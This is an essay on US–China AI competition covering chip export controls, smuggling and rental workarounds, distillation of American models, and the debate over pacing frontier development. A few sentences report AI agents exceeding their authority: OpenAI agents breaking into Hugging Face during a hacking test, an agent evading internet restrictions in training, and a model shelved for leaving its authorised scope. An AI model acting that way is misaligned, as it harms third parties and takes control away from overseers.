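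The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced it.

### The H200 decision

Trump loosened the controls on China in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, in return for a 25 percent fee. He said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Under a January 2026 rule, officials had to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. They still had to refuse sales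 to military users (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December and May, and that the BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. At 10^15 operations per second each, all the approved chips working together would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. No company could have used them all together, since the licences covered about two dozen buyers, but there were enough chips to change what Chinese developers could train.

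None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the BIS, told a House committee that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (Shepardson and Freifeld). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Part of the reason was that Chinese officials told the country's AI companies to hold off buying H200s to protect the domestic chip industry, 80,000 Hours (2026) reports. The H200 decision therefore explains almost none of China's progress in 2026.

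### Smuggling, Huawei and rented chips

Chinese developers still rely heavily on American hardware. 80,000 Hours, which wants slower AI development, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Developers also have three ways around the controls.

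The first is smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In one case smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, less than 1 percent of the 880,000 that officials approved. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, but enforcement can reduce it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

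Developers can also buy Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Memory is also scarce, and only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

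Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to a report quoted by the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials found that its CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses 384 chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses 72. This is an engineering achievement, but the extra chips require more memory, which Huawei is short of. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told the Commerce Department that Huawei's gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that a chip made only in Chinese factories would be a step backwards (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

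Rental is the largest of the three routes. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to use about 300 rented servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives.

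### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, the BIS announced a rule restricting chip rental, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide substantial compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner begins renting them to such a company (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

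"Substantial" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 10^15 operations per second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips for experiments and serving customers, but not enough to train a frontier model. The engineers with the suitcases would have been at about three times the limit if each of their servers held eight chips, as is common.

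The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A company could spread smaller rentals over unconnected centres. That would work for answering users' questions but badly for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Front companies are another weakness. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the BIS tried to address them by covering indirect customers and by presuming that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't give information about its customers. Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly.

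The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that officials once thought they lacked that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

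Scandal at Nvidia sped up other restrictions. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, admitted in November to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling chips to China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang told House members he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. The affair also helped three chip bills in Congress:

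- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory.
- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose American controls on foreign companies such as ASML.

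On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to agree to put all three bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on the final text. The White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bills (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a weaker measure removed from the defence bill, so the change in a year is considerable.

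### How far behind in compute China is

The estimate of a 16-fold American advantage in compute comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk applies it to the leading developers in each country, including compute that the Chinese developers rent abroad, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole. The estimate is necessarily rough because companies rarely publish how many chips they use and official statistics don't include smuggled chips.

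The IFP used past improvements in models to estimate how much time that advantage is worth, and got about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth about 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the expected lag in months is

lag = 3.25 × log₂(*R*).

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, an error in the ratio causes a proportionally smaller error in the lag. A true ratio of 8 would imply a lag of about 10 months, and a ratio of 32 about 16. By the same formula, a rule that halved Chinese developers' compute would eventually add about three months to their lag. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces 50 times as much AI compute as China. If Chinese developers had to rely on domestic chips alone and the ratio rose to 50, the expected lag would be about 18 months.

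The formula assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. Chinese engineers have found some excellent ways to save compute, but ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an overall advantage, because American developers can run more experiments and can copy what Chinese developers publish. The formula also predicts a lag about twice as long as the measured lag of six or seven months. Either the conversion is wrong, or Chinese developers are getting help from something besides chips.

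### How distillation works

The leading explanation is distillation. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) explains that distillation is appealing because a model's ability depends heavily on how much high-quality training data it gets, and distillation can produce such data automatically. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to copy a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

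Copying has become more valuable as American developers have shifted toward reinforcement learning, which now uses more than half their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that can see a good model's solutions can skip much of the trial and error behind them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

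In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September its count was nearly 200 million exchanges, of which it attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits architectural changes instead.

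*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington group that studies technology competition, acknowledges that these counts are allegations nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes the American campaign as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and competition in it, aligned with American interests. That may well be part of the motive, but the accusations could still be true.

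### How much distillation is worth

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a company gained from them. In February, Anthropic attributed some 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by May. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the reported campaigns very mixed and notes that much of the companies' use may have gone untracked.

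Estimates of distillation's effect are more useful in months. The IFP thinks China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which matches the formula's 6.5 months for two doublings. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation, the present gap (three to six months, according to Hindustan Times) could almost double. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that a lead of six to nine months would have been "a year to 18 months" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

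All three estimates imply that distillation roughly halves the lag, but there is little direct evidence for this. The IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments, in which a weak model learned from the full reasoning of a much stronger one. A Chinese frontier model has less to learn from an American one only a few months ahead, and American companies now hide their models' full reasoning. The IFP's numbers also fit the measured lag so closely (13 minus 6.5) that they leave no room for Chinese engineering, stolen secrets or published research, all of which must have contributed something.

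Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that distillation is useful early in training but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. SCSP makes no estimate in months. Its chart shows the best Chinese models coming within about 3 points of the best American models on Epoch's index in January 2025, then falling about 9 points behind by November. SCSP warns that such data cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

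ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two reported motives: fear of the White House's reaction, and Zhang's belief that a company which copies Claude can close the gap but will struggle to get ahead. He acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. This is rare evidence from inside China that distillation helps a great deal, and it is better evidence than a rival's accusation because the admission was awkward for him to make.

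Distillation is a form of fast following, which affects what would happen to China if American developers slowed down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes, much as Zhang does, that a developer with little compute can copy a leader's methods or train on its outputs, but needs better algorithms and data of its own to have a chance of overtaking the leader. Catching up by copying could still make it easier to overtake the leader later.

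American companies have recently made their models harder to copy. They hide the models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer access to Claude through overseas proxies. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect a model's programming skills, because the model has to send its commands to the customer's computer. The measures, which no law requires, may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

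### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported in November that these restrictions were slowing two of China's best developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source attributed part of the delay to safeguards against distillation and said the rental rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company claims, performs like models three or four times its size.

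Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. A person with knowledge of its operations said Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, and Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. Another source said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

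Reuters's account relies entirely on unnamed sources. Z.ai and Moonshot did not respond to its requests for comment, and a developer with a late model has an incentive to let people blame Washington. The story is still plausible, because it gives specific dates and The Information separately reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Model tests don't show the effect yet. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. If K4 arrives six months late, the lag should grow visibly in the first half of 2027, unless Alibaba or DeepSeek takes Moonshot's place.

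### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and its allies argue that the controls cost American companies revenue, push China to build its own chips and give up a market whose developers would otherwise depend on American technology. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed Chinese AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also said that China would not accept chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

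A former congressman, writing in Townhall, gives the best historical example of export controls damaging the industry they were meant to protect. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. He fears that customers who build on Huawei's chips now will later adopt Chinese software and services, and will be hard to win back.

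Export controls cost Nvidia some revenue, but not much while chips are scarce. Nvidia tells investors to expect nothing from China, yet it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Those sales cast doubt on Huang's claim that Chinese buyers refuse weaker products. Amazon expects to be short of computing power through 2027, so Nvidia can usually sell to American buyers the chips it can't sell to Alibaba. If supply catches up with demand, lost Chinese sales would start to reduce what Nvidia can spend on research.

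Controls probably encourage China to make its own chips. But Beijing was already trying to, and it discouraged purchases of the H200 when Washington allowed its sale. American sales can't do much to weaken Huawei if Chinese officials won't let companies buy. Also, Huawei's most pressing problem is a shortage of memory and chipmaking machines, which extra demand won't quickly solve. The satellite example is weaker here because other countries could already build good satellites in the 1990s, whereas only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. That could change over ten or fifteen years, and the controls give China a strong reason to develop its own.

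Huang's claim that the controls have not slowed China is hard to reconcile with the suitcases, the relabelled chips and the reported delays at Moonshot. Companies would not go to such trouble if they didn't need the chips. His opponents have to explain why Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier through four years of controls. The most likely explanation is that rental and distillation made up for much of the shortage. The government left rental largely unrestricted until November 2026, so the evidence so far comes from partial controls.

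The argument about lost markets is strongest outside China. After the rental rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, the *Financial Times* reported. Hospitals and banks there with no connection to China may still have to wait for an American licence. Huawei has few chips to offer them for now, because it can't meet demand at home. If Huawei overcomes its memory shortage while customers in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta are still waiting for Nvidia's servers, some will probably buy Chinese ones.

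## Whether China would overtake the United States if it slowed down

According to premise 4, China would not slow down if the United States did, and China would gain. In 2026, some of the people who build American AI began asking for a slowdown. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter about pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development to gain time for safety work. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it.

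Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that Trump opposed any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

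### A late release and a slower pace

Suppose the American lead is six months and Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever American ones do. A rule that makes American developers hold every finished model for one month then shortens the lead to no less than five months. Later models also come out a month late, but at the usual interval, so the lead does not shrink further. This assumes a company works on its next model while the finished one waits. If it has to stop work until officials clear the finished model, it loses another month each time.

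A slower rate of progress shrinks the lead further every year. If American developers progress 10 percent more slowly, they lose 1.2 months of their lead each year, so the six-month lead lasts five years. This holds if China's pace does not depend on America's. In the last column of the table, Chinese developers slow down too, losing half as much progress as American ones.

| American slowdown | Lead lost if China's pace is unchanged | How long a six-month lead lasts | How long it lasts if China loses half as much |
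|---|---|---|---|
| Every release one month late | 1 month, once | Indefinitely, at 5 months | Indefinitely, at 5.5 months |
| Progress 10% slower | 1.2 months a year | 5 years | 10 years |
| Progress 25% slower | 3 months a year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Progress 50% slower | 6 months a year | 1 year | 2 years |

A disclosure law like SB 53 probably slows developers less than anything in the table, since a few employees can write a safety plan while a model trains. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made this point in November 2025 and called the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Pacing, by contrast, is meant to slow developers down.

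### How much China depends on American progress

ChinaTalk's 3 December analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI starts with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Epoch measures the gap by release dates. ChinaTalk would add two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

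ChinaTalk then estimates how far behind China would be without fast following, which it compares to a cyclist riding close behind another to meet less wind. It adds the 6.5 months that the IFP thinks distillation is worth to the present lag of six to seven months, and gets 13 to 14 months. It says the true figure is probably higher, because followers gain in other ways too. American developers pay high prices for the newest training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and a few months later the sellers offer much of the same material to others for far less. Followers also benefit when researchers publish their methods or talk at parties, and when spies steal secrets.

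If American developers stopped altogether, these figures suggest that Chinese developers would draw level in roughly 6.5 to 13 months. Without copying, they would be about 13 months behind, and at their present pace they would need that long to reach a frontier that had stopped moving. Copying now saves them half of that time. If it kept saving them 6.5 months until they drew level, they would need only the other 6.5. But a developer that has almost matched a model has little left to learn from it, so the saving would shrink as the gap closed. If it shrank in proportion to the gap, drawing level would take the full 13 months. That assumption is equivalent to setting *k*, the share of an American delay that also delays Chinese developers, to one half.

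Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtake it. The comparison exaggerates China's dependence on the United States, since AI Under Heaven credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on efficiency. It better describes how they choose projects. A source told AI Under Heaven that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now.

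Chinese developers would also adapt to a long slowdown. With fewer new American models to learn from, they would have more reason to fund original research, and after a few years *k* might be much lower than it is today.

### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, the government restricts what developers can use, such as their compute or the AI systems that automate their research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. Under the IFP's conversion of compute into months, halving American compute would cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 16 to 8 and the expected lag from 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese developers still made up half of that lag by copying, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about five. Cutting American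 compute to a quarter would leave a lead of a little over three months.

That conversion is based on past models, which people designed, so it does not cover a ban on automated research. Such a ban could set the United States back much further if AI is about to make research much faster.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also argues that the United States could pace AI development without falling behind China, using a lower estimate of the US compute advantage, 9 to 1. Parrack would cap the compute that companies use for research and let them sell as much AI as they like. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. The United States, with nine units, could match that half and have 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times as much as China would have left. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run many more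 copies.

One objection that Parrack lists is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American developers had equal shares of US compute and China put all of its compute into one project, each developer would have only 2.25 times as much as that project. By the IFP's conversion, that is a lead of less than four months.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, developers keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before release. If they hold models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers go six months without newer models to copy, which sets them back about as much as copying helps them. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to stay about the same, and perhaps to widen.

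If American companies tested their models for longer before release, the gap that customers see between American and Chinese models would probably shrink at first. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on sale, while American companies had nothing newer to offer. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. It also does not count this scenario as pacing, since the models' abilities would grow as fast as before. Longer testing would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

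ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate. This conclusion depends heavily on how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones, and the IFP had little evidence on that. Beren says that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would not slow them substantially. If that is right, *k* is close to zero and the table's middle columns apply.

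The new defences against distillation should increase the American lead, but they also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. The United States can delay for at most *L* ÷ (1 − *k*) before China draws level. With copying, that is 6.5 ÷ 0.5, or 13 months. If the defences ended copying completely, the lead would grow to 13 months and *k* would fall to zero, so the limit would still be 13 months, although the United States would be further ahead for most of that time. Supporters of pacing therefore can't assume both that these defences will widen the lead and that an American slowdown will slow China by leaving it fewer models to copy.

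### The case that every month counts

Amodei himself accepts, in a passage that Qian quotes, that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the slowdown exceeds that lead. David Sacks is less willing to give up any of it. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If China's pace does not depend on America's, a one-month delay would remove between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about the lead, but his argument could still be right.

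Beijing is unlikely to slow down by choice. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology research at Trivium, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Unless that changes, Chinese developers would slow down only if they had less to copy or fewer chips.

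A Chinese breakthrough could make all these estimates wrong. By the IFP's conversion, a training method that needed a quarter as much compute would gain China 6.5 months, the whole measured lead. Kimi K3 caused a scare of this kind in July. On ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said that the United States had been pulling further ahead in the preceding months, and that everyone in American AI was now "a little bit afraid". American developers can adopt a Chinese method once it is public, and they have more chips to use it on. They could not adopt a method that its inventors kept secret, and secrecy would become more likely if Beijing adopted its proposed controls on exporting weights and source code.

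Some evidence suggests that China could catch up even without an American slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. The projection also assumes that open models would keep improving as quickly when they had almost caught up and had little left to follow.

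Sacks's best argument rests on AI speeding up AI research. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei doesn't think today's models can build their successors without people, but he thinks models may be able to in the near future.

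A small lead would be more valuable if AI sped up AI research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once models reach a certain level, and American developers reach that level six months before Chinese ones. In those six months, the American developers make as much progress as used to take a year. Their lead is still six months, but the difference in ability between the two countries' models has doubled.

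If Washington forbade its developers to use AI in this way and Beijing did not, Chinese developers would reach the same level six months after American ones, double their research speed and catch up after another six months. If AI made research ten times faster, they would need only about 20 days to catch up. In that case, Washington would have little time to notice its mistake and lift the ban.

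Chinese developers probably couldn't speed up that much, because they would have fewer chips to run automated researchers and their experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when the two have equally good models. But the extra compute helps only if American developers are free to use it.

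An earlier argument for protecting the lead is that the United States should save it for the most dangerous stage, when it would need time to work on safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, warns that countries in a close race to superintelligence would feel forced to abandon caution, so every month of lead would matter for safety too. Amodei thinks the most dangerous stage is already near enough to justify slowing down. He argues that doing so made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

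In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei proposes a compromise in which Congress would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest.

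Six of Anthropic's 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and six legal waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic's wait would add little time for safety work, but the legal wait could still use up the whole lead if China's pace did not change.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

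Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives a small, imperfect test of what happens to the gap. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After an agent got around internet restrictions during training in September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It gave no end date. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Parrack thinks failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

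Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to a particular incident. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

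If China's progress didn't depend on America's and all the frontier American labs had paused, the lead should have shrunk by a few weeks. The available measurements can't show whether it did, because they come from different tests and differ by more than a few weeks. Mozilla estimated the lead at 4.4 months, using data up to 1 September. By early December, estimates ranged from Raschka's three months to the nine months that Ahmed thought possible.

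American developers also strengthened their defences against distillation during the same months. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. In November the government restricted chip rental, and Reuters linked both changes to delays at Z.ai. Either change could have offset any lead the United States lost by pausing.

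Other American companies also kept working during the pauses. The lead depends on the best American model, so a pause at OpenAI doesn't reduce it if Google or Anthropic has an equally good model. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. The 2026 pauses therefore suggest that one company can stop for a few weeks without the country losing its lead, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a law that slowed every developer at once.

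Anthropic's delay had also barely begun by early December. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will reach users later than planned, and the delay could affect Chinese developers only after the planned release date. Comparing Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, with ByteDance, which has renounced copying, might be more informative than looking at the overall gap. If Chinese developers depend on new American models, Alibaba should slow down more than ByteDance when the next Claude is late. If both keep their pace, *k* is probably small.

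### How large a lead would be enough

People in Washington told Qian that stricter chip controls and defences against distillation would extend the United States' lead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development. She asked them how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

She sees the obstacle as mainly psychological. People who fear losing can always find some Chinese advantage to worry about, even one that matters little at the frontier. They cite China's data, for example. But she notes that Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and that big Chinese platforms stop outsiders from collecting their data, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent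 argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Her argument is convincing against anyone who promises to accept a slowdown once the lead is big enough but won't name a figure. It is less convincing against officials who want as large a lead as they can get, since every extra month gives them more room for delay or error. They also have to act on uncertain measurements of the lead. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and an official who plans around a nine-month lead could be badly wrong if the true lead is three months.

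One way to choose a figure is to start with how much time safety work needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If Chinese developers lose half as much progress as American ones, a 6.5-month lead allows a 13-month delay, and adding ChinaTalk's two months to the lead would extend the delay to 17 months. A two-year delay would require a 12-month lead. If an American slowdown doesn't affect China's pace, the United States needs a lead as long as the delay, so even 8.5 months would be too short for a one-year delay.

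Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would be far too short to make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that to take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

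## Leading in the use of AI, at home and abroad

According to Premise 5, the American lead in AI is worth more than the harms that light rules fail to prevent. Much of the lead's value depends on how widely Americans use AI. Suppose the best American model makes people 10 percent more productive in the work they use it for, and the best Chinese model makes them 9 percent more productive. If Americans use their model in a fifth of their work and Chinese workers use theirs in two-fifths, output rises by 2 percent in the United States and 3.6 percent in China. To match China's gain, Americans would have to use AI in 36 percent of their work or get a model that helps them almost twice as much.

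### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for diffusion in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the country that uses general-purpose technologies most widely gains the most, wherever they were invented. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries. Ding disputes an older theory that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, and thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. Five reviewers and Ding debate his theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

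In the second industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists and chemical industry. American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. The United States became the leading economy. A century later, Japan excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses used computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

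Ding's explanation is the supply of ordinary engineers. A new machine rarely suits every factory, so someone has to adapt it to each use, and a country with only a few brilliant inventors soon runs short of people to do this. He calls the schools and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". In industrial Britain it included evening lectures for mechanics. In the computer age it was mostly university degrees. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* attributes America's win over Japan to its broad base of software engineers and computer scientists.

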